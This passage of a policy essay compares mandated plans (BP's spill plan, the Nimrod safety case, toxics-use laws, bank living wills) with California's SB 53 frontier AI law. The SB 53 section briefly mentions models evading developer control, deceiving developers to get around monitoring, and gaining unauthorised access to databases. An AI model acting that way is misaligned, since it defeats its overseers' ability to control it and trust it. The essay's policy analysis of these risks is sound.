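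The bureau did commission research on the questions its predecessor had skipped. *Worst Case Discharge Analysis* (Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) studied the size of possible blowouts. A companion volume, BSEE's *Oil Spill Response Equipment Capabilities Analysis* (2017), modelled where oil would drift from selected wells and examined how long the available equipment would take to arrive and how much oil it could recover. A substantive review needs this kind of work, but the first volume came almost six years after the spill.

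For the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases" written by the armed forces and their regulator, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each aircraft type would have one Risk Case for its whole life, backed by one register of risks. The ministry drew up a plan to carry out his recommendations, and Haddon-Cave praised its speed and thoroughness.

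Recommendations and the plans to implement them deserve the same suspicion as the documents they criticise. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) argues that reports on the lessons of a disaster are often fantasy documents too, because officials produce them to prove that they have "done something". Until the next disaster, it is hard to test whether anyone learned the lessons.

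### Signs that a plan is empty

The clearest warning sign in either document was the list of open hazards in the Nimrod safety case. A reader with no engineering knowledge could have counted them and asked why the work was presented as complete.

Figures given without calculations are nearly as telling. BP's estimate of 250,000 barrels a day may have been reasonable, but readers had to take it on trust. Figures in the same plan may also not match. BP listed skimmers that could recover almost 492,000 barrels a day but storage at sea for only about 300,000, which the skimmers would have filled in roughly 15 hours. Barges might have emptied the tanks in time, but a reviewer should have looked for a barge schedule that showed this.

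Too much precision is another warning sign. BP's plan advised staff to round their estimates of a spill's size so that nobody would mistake them for exact measurements. Yet BP gave its skimming capacity as 491,721 barrels a day, as Legal Planet's *Another Information Gap in the Gulf* (2010) noted.

Omissions are harder to see, but a reader can find them by thinking of the worst thing that could happen and looking for the page that deals with it. Rick Steiner, a marine professor on PEER's board, could not find a page in BP's plan that explained how to stop a deepwater well from flowing. A reviewer checking only for conformity with the regulations would not have noticed the omission, because the regulations did not require such an explanation.

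Copied text shows that nobody read a document carefully, but it is weaker evidence about whether the plan would work. Deleting the references to walruses from BP's plan would not have helped the company recover more oil. The length of BP's "Quick Guide" is more worrying, because people would have to use it in an emergency. BP described the guide as "concise", but it ran to 116 pages, compared with 28 for Shell's.

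An author who knows these signs can remove them all without improving the plan. It is harder to disguise whether the people who would carry out the plan know what is in it. An official at Kinloss could have checked this by asking a few mechanics.

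## Factory pollution plans and bank resolution plans

To learn what required plans usually achieve, a researcher needs to compare companies that had to plan with similar companies that didn't. Accident inquiries don't offer this comparison, but laws on toxic chemicals made it possible, because 14 American states required factories to plan how to reduce the risks from these chemicals and other states did not.

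Since 2012, large banks have had to submit plans to American regulators explaining how they could fail without a government rescue. Regulators have rejected some of these plans, and in one case they restricted a bank's growth until it corrected its plan.

### Planning laws in 14 states

The state laws required a factory to review how it used toxic chemicals and set its own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. They did not prescribe equipment or limit releases, and some did not require the factory to carry out its plan. If planning laws produce only paperwork, these should have been among the least effective.

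In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the chemicals that factories release each year. She tested whether plants under the planning laws cut their releases more than other plants did, and whether they did more "source reduction", which means changing a process or material so that it creates less toxic waste.

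Bennear compared the change in releases in states with planning laws to the change in states without them. Comparing the two groups in a single year would have been misleading, because a state with a large chemical industry may be more likely to pass such a law. Looking only at states with the laws would also have been misleading, because releases were falling across the country. Suppose, to use invented figures, that releases fell by 50% in states with the laws and by 30% elsewhere over the same years. The 30% fall probably would have happened anyway, so only the additional 20 percentage points count as an effect of the laws.

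Bennear estimated that the laws reduced releases by about 30%. Plants that had to plan were also more likely to undertake source reduction. She could detect the effect on releases for about six years after a state adopted its law, but not after that.

Her method assumes that releases in the two groups of states would have changed at the same rate without the planning laws. A state that passes a planning law may also be inspecting factories more often or tightening other rules, and the effects of those changes could be mistaken for effects of the planning law. But for this to explain the result, 14 states would have had to make such changes at about the time they adopted their laws, which is less likely than a single state doing so.

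The more serious problem is that factories report their own releases. Most estimate the amounts, and a plant manager who has just written a plan to cut pollution may prefer an estimate that shows progress. Factories also report a chemical only if they handle more than a threshold amount, so a plant that drops from just above the threshold to just below it seems to have eliminated its releases, although it may have changed very little.

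The bias could also run the other way, since a factory that studies its chemicals closely may find releases it had been missing. A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports. It also used the dates when states adopted their programmes, and found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. But it relied on the same federal database, so it cannot show whether the reports were accurate.

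Misreporting would explain Bennear's result only if plants in the planning states changed their reporting more than plants elsewhere. They may have, because the laws drew managers' attention to the figures. Her study is still much better evidence than the vocational audits or the accident inquiries, which had no comparison group.

### The Massachusetts programme

Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. According to TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Act Overview*, factories covered by the Act must report their use of listed chemicals every year, pay an annual fee, and go through a planning process every two years. In that process, they must examine how and why they use each chemical and identify safer technologies or processes, but they do not have to adopt them.

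The Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI) reported that between 1990 and 2016 Massachusetts companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 66%, the toxic waste their processes generated by 72%, and their on-site releases by 92%. These figures are weaker evidence than Bennear's because they compare the state only with its own past, during a period when many American factories closed and federal pollution rules became stricter. The institute also has an interest in the programme's success, because the Act created it.

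Besides requiring plans, the *Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act* sets a statewide reduction goal, provides for a profession of toxics use reduction planners, and includes an office that gives factories technical help. A report by the state's environmental agency, MassDEP (2025), describes courses that train people to prepare, review and approve the plans. A factory's plan therefore goes through someone who knows how other factories have solved similar problems, whereas people writing vocational state plans had only a federal guide.

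### Why factories might act on plans they could ignore

The simplest explanation is that some of the improvements saved money. Factories have to buy toxic chemicals, store them safely and pay to dispose of the waste. A factory that found a cheaper process had its own reason to adopt it, so the law only had to make factories look for one, as in Coglianese and Lazer's model.

This would also explain why the effect faded. A factory that reviews its processes for the first time may find several cheap improvements, but by the third or fourth review it will have made most of them. Bennear's results are also consistent with another explanation, that managers took the first plan seriously and later copied it.

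Companies did not have to carry out their plans, which may even have made the plans more honest, because a Massachusetts engineer could list a costly option without committing the company to pay for it.

Publicity may also have helped, because neighbours and journalists can use the public federal database to see which plants release the most. But factories in the other states had to report to the same database, so publicity alone cannot explain the difference Bennear found. For publicity to have contributed to that difference, the planning laws would have had to give managers a better idea of how to respond to it.

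Banks have less reason to act on their plans voluntarily. Lenders charge a bank less interest if they expect the government to rescue it, and the bank loses that advantage once it becomes easy to close. Simplifying a large bank is also expensive. Regulators therefore need to be able to judge a bank's plan and penalise the bank if the plan is bad.

### The power to reject a bank's plan

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 without preparing for it. GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016) describes the bankruptcy. Lehman consisted of thousands of legal entities, and its lines of business spanned multiple entities. The filing allowed trading partners to terminate more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, which are agreements whose value depends on the price of something else. The people winding up the company had to retrieve information from 2,700 software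 applications. Lehman's collapse deepened the financial crisis, and the government spent tens of billions of dollars supporting other large firms.

Congress responded in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 by requiring large banks to file resolution plans, often called "living wills". Each plan must explain how the company could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly and without serious damage to the financial system. The requirement originally applied to bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. Two agencies review the plans: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes charge of failed banks.

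If both agencies agree that a plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, the Act gives them a series of increasingly severe steps:

1. They notify the company of the plan's deficiencies, and it must submit a revised plan that corrects them.
2. If the revised plan does not correct them, the agencies can make the company hold more capital or more readily available cash, or restrict its growth, activities or operations.
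3. If the company still has not corrected them two years after those measures began, the agencies can order it to sell parts of its business.

Officials can use the milder penalties without defeating the purpose of the law, whereas cutting off a vocational or Medicaid grant would defeat it. A ban on acquisitions mostly hurts the bank and its shareholders, so the bank has reason to believe regulators will impose it.

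Requiring both agencies to agree weakens the power. Either agency can conclude that a plan would fail, but the bank faces no penalty under the Act unless the other agrees.

### The 2014 letters

The 11 largest filers, seven American banks and four European ones, submitted their first plans in 2012. When the agencies issued the rule, they had said they did not expect to find the early plans deficient. The agencies gave the banks general guidance in April 2013, and the banks filed again that October.

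The agencies sent each bank a letter about its second plan in August 2014, ten months after receiving it. By then the banks had filed their third. Cleary Gottlieb (2014), a law firm that advises banks, wrote that these letters were the first feedback specific to each company, and that the earlier lack of such feedback had "significantly impaired" the process. The firm's clients would prefer to blame the regulators, but GAO also found that the annual cycle left too little time, since reviews took about nine months on average.

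The letters were much more demanding than anything the Office of Education sent to a state. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014) summarises two common faults in the plans. The banks had made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave in a crisis. They had also failed "to make, or even to identify" the changes to their structure that would help them fail in an orderly way. The law was meant to make the banks easier to close, but the plans in effect described how the banks would go bankrupt with their existing structure.

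The agencies told the banks to simplify their legal structures, make their parent companies easier to put through bankruptcy, and change their financial contracts so that trading partners could not all end them at once. The banks also had to keep shared services such as computer systems running during a failure, and show that they could produce reliable information quickly.

The FDIC's board found all 11 plans not credible. The Federal Reserve did not join the finding, so none of the penalties applied. But both agencies warned that they expected to use their joint power if the banks' 2015 plans did not respond to the letters.

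Regulators met each bank in September 2014 to discuss its letter and later offered to review parts of its next plan in advance. In February 2015 they sent comments on these previews, pointing out assumptions that the banks could not make or had not supported. The regulators later rejected several of the plans they had commented on, so their comments did not become the kind of coaching that the states received in 1917.

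### Five rejections and a penalty

On 13 April 2016 the agencies jointly found that the 2015 plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) set a 1 October deadline for the five banks to correct the deficiencies.

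The agencies disagreed about two other banks' plans. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. Both banks had to address the weaknesses the agencies had jointly identified, but neither faced the October deadline. Of the eight largest American banks, only Citigroup avoided rejection by either agency, and it too had shortcomings to correct.

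Four of the five banks satisfied the regulators with their October submissions. Wells Fargo had corrected its deficiency in governance, but not those in its legal structure and shared services. In December the agencies banned it from setting up international banks or acquiring any company that was not a bank, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). The agencies said that if its March 2017 submission was inadequate, they would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their September 2016 level, and after two years they could order it to sell parts of its business.

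Wells Fargo submitted another revision, and the agencies lifted the restrictions on 24 April 2017 (Federal Reserve 2017). The bank had corrected the remaining deficiencies a little over four months after the penalty began. It had been working on them since April 2016, so it might have finished at about the same time without the penalty. But it had already missed one deadline, and the restrictions gave it another reason to meet the next.

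These events show that when the regulators considered a plan inadequate, they could get the bank to change it. But the same regulators decided when each deficiency was gone, so their decisions do not establish that the corrected plans would work.

### What the banks changed

The banks also changed how they did business. GAO examined the public sections of the 2015 plans filed by the 11 banks that had received the August 2014 letters. Each demand had led most of them to report some action:

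| What the regulators demanded | What the banks reported by 2015 |
|---|---|
| A simpler legal structure | At least 9 had closed, sold or regrouped companies, left lines of business, or separated their retail and institutional brokers |
| A parent company that can go bankrupt while its subsidiaries keep operating | At least 6 had parent companies that avoided short-term debt, limited their derivatives, or did not let subsidiaries guarantee their debt |
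| Contracts that trading partners can't immediately cancel | At least 8 had joined an industry agreement that pauses cancellation rights |
| Shared services that continue during a failure | At least 10 had made plans to keep key staff, moved services into separate companies, or strengthened agreements between their companies |
| Reliable information at short notice | At least 10 had improved their records of collateral or their information systems |

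Several of these changes correspond to problems Lehman had. For example, if the industry agreement had covered Lehman's contracts, the firm's trading partners would have had to pause before terminating them.

The figures come from the banks' own descriptions, and a bank could qualify by taking only one of the listed actions. The regulators rejected the 2015 plans of 4 of these 11 banks, so they evidently thought some had not done enough. The banks also had other reasons to make these changes. A separate Federal Reserve rule required the four European banks to put their American subsidiaries under a single American parent company, and some banks told GAO that living wills had only accelerated or expanded projects they had already begun. Even so, the changes followed the demands in the letters closely enough that the letters probably caused some of them.

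GAO also interviewed 25 companies. The larger ones generally said that planning had improved parts of their business. One, for example, examined its contracts and found ways to stop trouble in one subsidiary from spreading to others. Most of the 15 smaller companies said they had gained little or nothing. One, which was allowed to file a shortened plan, called it just another report. Most of these smaller companies posed little threat to the financial system, and several saw nothing to change because they were already simple.

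### How the bank reviews differed from earlier ones

The agencies began with a conformity review, as education officials had, and allowed about two weeks for it. Teams then spent about two months studying each large bank's strategy and about two more comparing particular issues across banks. The Federal Reserve assigned 144 people to the plans that the 11 banks filed in 2015, more than twice as many as the Office of Education had for all vocational education in 1974.

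The reviewers checked whether plans were workable as well as complete. The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* describes how they assessed whether each bank had enough money in the right subsidiaries, whether its computers could produce the necessary figures, and whether its strategy would work in different kinds of failure. BP's regulator could have asked similar questions about the company's oil skimmers.

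One of the seven main areas they assessed was "responsiveness", meaning whether the bank had acted on earlier feedback. A bank had to submit each new plan to an agency that had a record of its earlier requests, whereas a state could repeat the same promise in one vocational plan after another.

Some of the same people also reviewed the plans year after year. The FDIC set up a permanent office for complex financial companies in 2010, although it borrowed staff from other regions in the early years, which limited continuity. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that their staff had become more efficient and could give more specific guidance as they learned more about each company. Long familiarity can also make people lenient, as it did with the Nimrod.

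Feedback, resubmission and the threat of penalties worked together, so their separate effects are hard to measure. The banks had made structural changes by July 2015, before any joint rejection, which suggests that detailed feedback and a credible warning were enough to get them started. But after four years of filings, the five banks still had not produced acceptable plans. Four of them fixed their deficiencies within six months of receiving a specific list, a deadline and the prospect of a penalty.

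Nine of the larger companies gave GAO cost estimates ranging from $500,000 to $105 million per plan, although they did not all count the same costs. One company estimated that its employees spent about a million hours a year on the work. Most of the larger companies said they had not needed to cut much elsewhere to pay for it.

### Secrecy and the lack of real tests

The public could not check most of this work. Each plan has a public section and a much more important confidential one. Nearly all the academics and credit rating agencies that GAO interviewed found the first three years of public sections uninformative, though most of those GAO asked again thought the 2015 versions were better. The regulators also kept secret how they decided whether a plan was credible, and banks could not discuss their feedback with one another. One bank told GAO it did not know what the regulators meant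 by a "rational and less complex" legal structure.

GAO recommended in a report of 12 April 2016 that the agencies disclose how they judged plans. The agencies published an account of their method the next day, and the Federal Reserve released the letters to the eight American banks. Outsiders could now see what each bank had to correct but still could not read the full plans.

A more basic criticism is that a bank may never use its living will. The plan does not bind a bankruptcy court, and a failing bank does not have to file for bankruptcy. Around half of the larger companies and other experts who spoke to GAO did not expect anyone to follow a plan step by step in a real failure. Several thought that planning was useful but the written plan was not, because a real crisis would differ from the one in the plan. Most large American banks planned to put only the parent company into bankruptcy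 while its subsidiaries stayed open, a strategy that no large bank had tested in court when GAO reported.

The bank failures of March 2023 gave critics more grounds for criticism, although they did not directly test the largest American banks' plans. Silicon Valley Bank failed after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Its parent company did not have to file a living will, because Congress had raised the size threshold in 2018 and regulators had then exempted companies like it. A separate FDIC rule required the bank itself to have a plan for giving depositors access to their insured money within one business day, but more than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The government protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later.

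Credit Suisse is a more troubling case for the living wills, because it was one of the 11 banks that had been filing them since 2012. When it collapsed that same month, the Swiss government arranged for its rival UBS to take it over, with public guarantees, instead of using the resolution process the authorities had prepared. The American plan covered mainly Credit Suisse's American business, so the takeover does not prove that the plan was bad. But after years of preparation on both sides of the Atlantic, officials were still not convinced that they could let the bank fail in an orderly way. The changes a bank makes beforehand may still help, but only if officials are willing to use them.

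### Fewer filings and lighter reviews by 2026

Under a 2019 rule, the agencies no longer require a plan every year. Companies generally file every two or three years, depending on their size and risk, according to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*. This gives banks more time to act on feedback, as GAO had recommended in 2016, but a bad plan can also stay in place longer.

In May 2026 the agencies published their feedback on the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. They found no deficiencies, and no shortcomings, which are less serious. RegReport's *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest banks’ 2025 resolution plans* (2026) reports that the agencies also decided that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had fixed the weaknesses related to derivatives in their 2023 plans. These results could mean that supervision has succeeded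 after more than a decade of corrections, or that it has become weaker.

There is some evidence that the reviewers had become less demanding. The law firm Moore & Van Allen argues in *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* that the agencies were moving away from prescriptive standards and making the largest banks responsible for examining their own capabilities. The agencies also sent the same template letter to 53 of the foreign banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agency feedback letters 2026* (2026). The letter was far less detailed than the criticism of 2014, though that may have been reasonable for banks with small American operations.

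In September 2026 the agencies expressed "significant uncertainty" about whether American Express's plan was feasible. They did not issue a formal deficiency against American Express or any of the 14 other banks in that round, according to Sanneh (2026), *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*. The Act's penalties do not apply without a joint finding of deficiency, so American Express had a reason to respond but faced no immediate penalty.

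In June 2026 the FDIC proposed reducing the planning requirements for big banks. Bautzer (2026), in *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering*, found some support for the cuts but also lingering concerns. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*, reports that the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, wants to replace banks' long narratives with rapid access to the operating data that officials would need during a failure. This could weaken the process if banks no longer have to explain a strategy that a reviewer can reject. But an examiner can test access to the data before a crisis by asking for it without warning and timing how long the bank takes to provide it.

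## California's frontier AI law and its New York and Illinois counterparts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law and risks a fine. No official has to read or approve the framework before the developer releases a model. American bank regulators can reject a resolution plan and restrict the bank until it writes a better one, but California's officials have no such power over AI developers.

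Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on it, and both start to apply on 1 January 2027.

### Which developers and risks the law covers

The Act applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*). The count includes fine-tuning and other later changes, so a company can exceed the threshold by further training an existing model.

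Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only they must write a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the Act sets no fine for a smaller company that ignores these duties. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model and few customers could be exempt from most of the Act's duties. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that it might then need to pass another law.

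The Act is concerned only with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
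- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information already available elsewhere, lawful activities of the federal government and falls in share prices. It also excludes harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents, however large the total, because the harm must come from a single incident.

### What a safety framework must address

A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects:

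1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. setting capability thresholds and testing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards in response to the results
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
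7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The word "approaches" gives the developer a lot of freedom. To take two invented examples on the fifth subject, outside testing, one company might write that it "consults outside experts where appropriate", and another that two outside laboratories will test every new model for at least three weeks before release. Both describe an approach, but only the second company has made a commitment that an outsider could catch it breaking.

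The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) confirms that legislators intended this freedom. According to the analysis, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could cover the subject of outside testing by stating that it uses no outside testers.

The law therefore exposes a company that writes carefully to more risk than one that writes vaguely. The careful company could face a fine if a laboratory finishes a day early. Judge Thomas gave the same warning about air plans.

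A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The commitments in a framework bind the developer only until it changes them, which it can do without anyone's consent. California, by contrast, needs the EPA's approval to weaken an approved air plan.

The 30 days also allow a gap between a change and its publication. Suppose the second company cuts its outside testing from three weeks to three days on a Monday, releases a model that Friday and publishes the change a month later. The Act doesn't specify which version of the framework bound the company on that Friday. The attorney general could argue that the old version, still on the company's website, misled the public during that month.

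### Reports on releases, internal use and incidents

A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. Developers can release the report with the model, so outsiders may have no chance to read it before the public starts using the model.

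A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, even though that may be its most capable model. Instead, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

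Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.

The definition of an incident is narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also report any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

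Safety investigators learn a lot from near misses, but this definition excludes most of them. The duct rupture on one Nimrod, almost two years before another caught fire, would not have met an equivalent test because nobody died. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists more recent warnings. AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Neither would obviously count as a critical safety incident. The report advises that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

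### Redactions, misleading statements and whistleblowers

A developer can black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The Act does not require it to show that version to an official, though an attorney general investigating the company would presumably ask for it.

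The bans on misleading statements make the published documents more reliable. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Even with this exception, the attorney general may have a case against a developer with a vague framework, because an assurance too general to count as a commitment can still be false. For example, a company that writes that it "regularly reviews" its safeguards but never does may have broken the law.

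An outsider would usually need an employee's help to find that out. The Act bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

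An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a judge for an immediate order. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The Act's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger isn't covered. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is probably too strong, because the Act preserves an older law under which other employees can report violations of the Act. But those employees lack the new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Such dangers may be common because the Act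 defines a safety framework so loosely.

### No approval before release

Under the Act, a developer posts its framework on its own website and can release a model the same day. It doesn't file the framework with an agency, and no official approves or rejects it.

Federal education officials at least checked that vocational plans contained the required statements. California has assigned no one to do even that. Anyone can compare a published framework with the ten required subjects, and the attorney general could sue a developer that left one out, because failing to publish "a compliant document" is a violation. But a framework that covers all ten subjects badly is still compliant. If a developer sets its capability thresholds so high that no model will reach them for years, no official can send the framework back.

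The Act also doesn't set up a regular performance review. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough."

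### What legislators dropped

In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a much stricter first version of this law. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have created a state board to oversee compliance and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). Fines would have been a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Critics considered the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to models that anyone can download and modify, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

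Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted any rules to be based on evidence and to change with the technology. He then appointed a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more openness from companies, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these recommendations in July, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

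Legislators then weakened SB 53 in turn. The Assembly committee's analysis gives the reason in four words, "to address opposition concerns", and lists the changes:

- They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature each year.
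- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They made assessments of internal use confidential.
- They limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The bill's opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies. Anthropic, which would have to comply, supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to industry lobbying. That fits the committee's account, although legislators also had reason to be cautious because the governor had just vetoed a stronger bill.

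The audits were probably the greatest loss. They would have given the state a regular outside review of each company's performance, and developers would have had more than four years to prepare.

### Why supporters preferred disclosure

Some of the law's supporters thought disclosure was the better method, as well as the one that could pass. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and its allies argued that developers should disclose their methods but the state should not dictate them. Companies had already promised to manage the most severe risks, but no law required them to tell the public how. The Secure AI Project called the new duties minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily.

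If so, the law could not have changed much on the day it took effect. It would mainly stop companies from abandoning their promises when competition made them harder to keep, and bring less open companies up to the level of the others. The legislature stated the second purpose in the Act, finding that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public.

John Bailey makes a broader case for mandated transparency in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. Coglianese and Crum made a similar argument for required planning. If a law had required a particular test in 2025, the test might have been obsolete by 2026,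 and developers would still have had to spend time running it.

Bailey's argument is persuasive against fixed technical standards but doesn't count against audits. An auditor can check whether a company carried out its own framework without the law naming any test, and can adjust the audit when the framework changes.

Supporters also hope that disclosure will teach governments what to require later. The Carnegie report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in bad policy and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks. For this to work, the disclosures have to be informative and true. Ziosi and her co-authors write that the approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim, but SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a developer or test a model. They recognise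 part of the problem, since they want California to strengthen the system of outside evaluation. (One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.)

### SB 53 beside the Act of 1917

Section 8 of the Smith–Hughes Act required each state to write a plan for vocational education. Like SB 53, it listed the topics to be covered and left the plan's author to supply most of the content.

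| | Smith–Hughes Act (1917) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A state board | A large frontier developer |
| Approval test | The Federal Board must find that the plan conforms to the Act's provisions and purposes | None |
| Payment | A yearly federal grant, which the state or local community matches | None |
| Report | A yearly report to the Federal Board | A public report with each new model, confidential summaries on internal use, and incident reports |
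| Remedy | The Federal Board withholds the grant, and the state can appeal to Congress | The attorney general sues for up to $1 million per violation |

Both laws let whoever writes the plan cover a required topic without committing to much. Minnesota could promise its trade schools "adequate" equipment, and a developer can promise safeguards that it considers appropriate.

Unlike Smith–Hughes, California's Act is mandatory and pays developers nothing. Minnesota could have declined the federal money along with its conditions, but a company that meets the Act's definition must write a framework.

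The two laws also differ in the consequences of breaking a promise. A state that broke a promise in its vocational plan risked only its grant. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it fails to do what its framework promises, even if the statute doesn't mention the thing promised. A developer can therefore create a legal duty for itself by adding a sentence to its framework. It must also publish the framework, so customers, rivals and journalists can look for breaches.

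The Federal Board had more power at the outset than California does, because it could reject a state's plan and withhold funding. California must accept any framework a developer publishes, provided it covers the ten subjects. A framework full of commitments binds the developer more tightly than a state plan bound the state, but one that contains only assurances is weaker than the vocational plans because California has not agreed to it.

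### What a violation could cost

Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter" (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes. The $10 million maximum in the earlier bill would have equaled about 78 minutes of revenue.

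Revenue overstates what a company can afford, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. But a $1 million fine would have increased that loss by less than 0.2%.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm carries out a plan only if doing so costs less than the expected penalty. Suppose that keeping a commitment would delay a new model by a week, and that the delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million (the 1% is invented). Even if the company were certain that the state would catch it and impose the maximum fine, it would save about $12 million by breaking the commitment.

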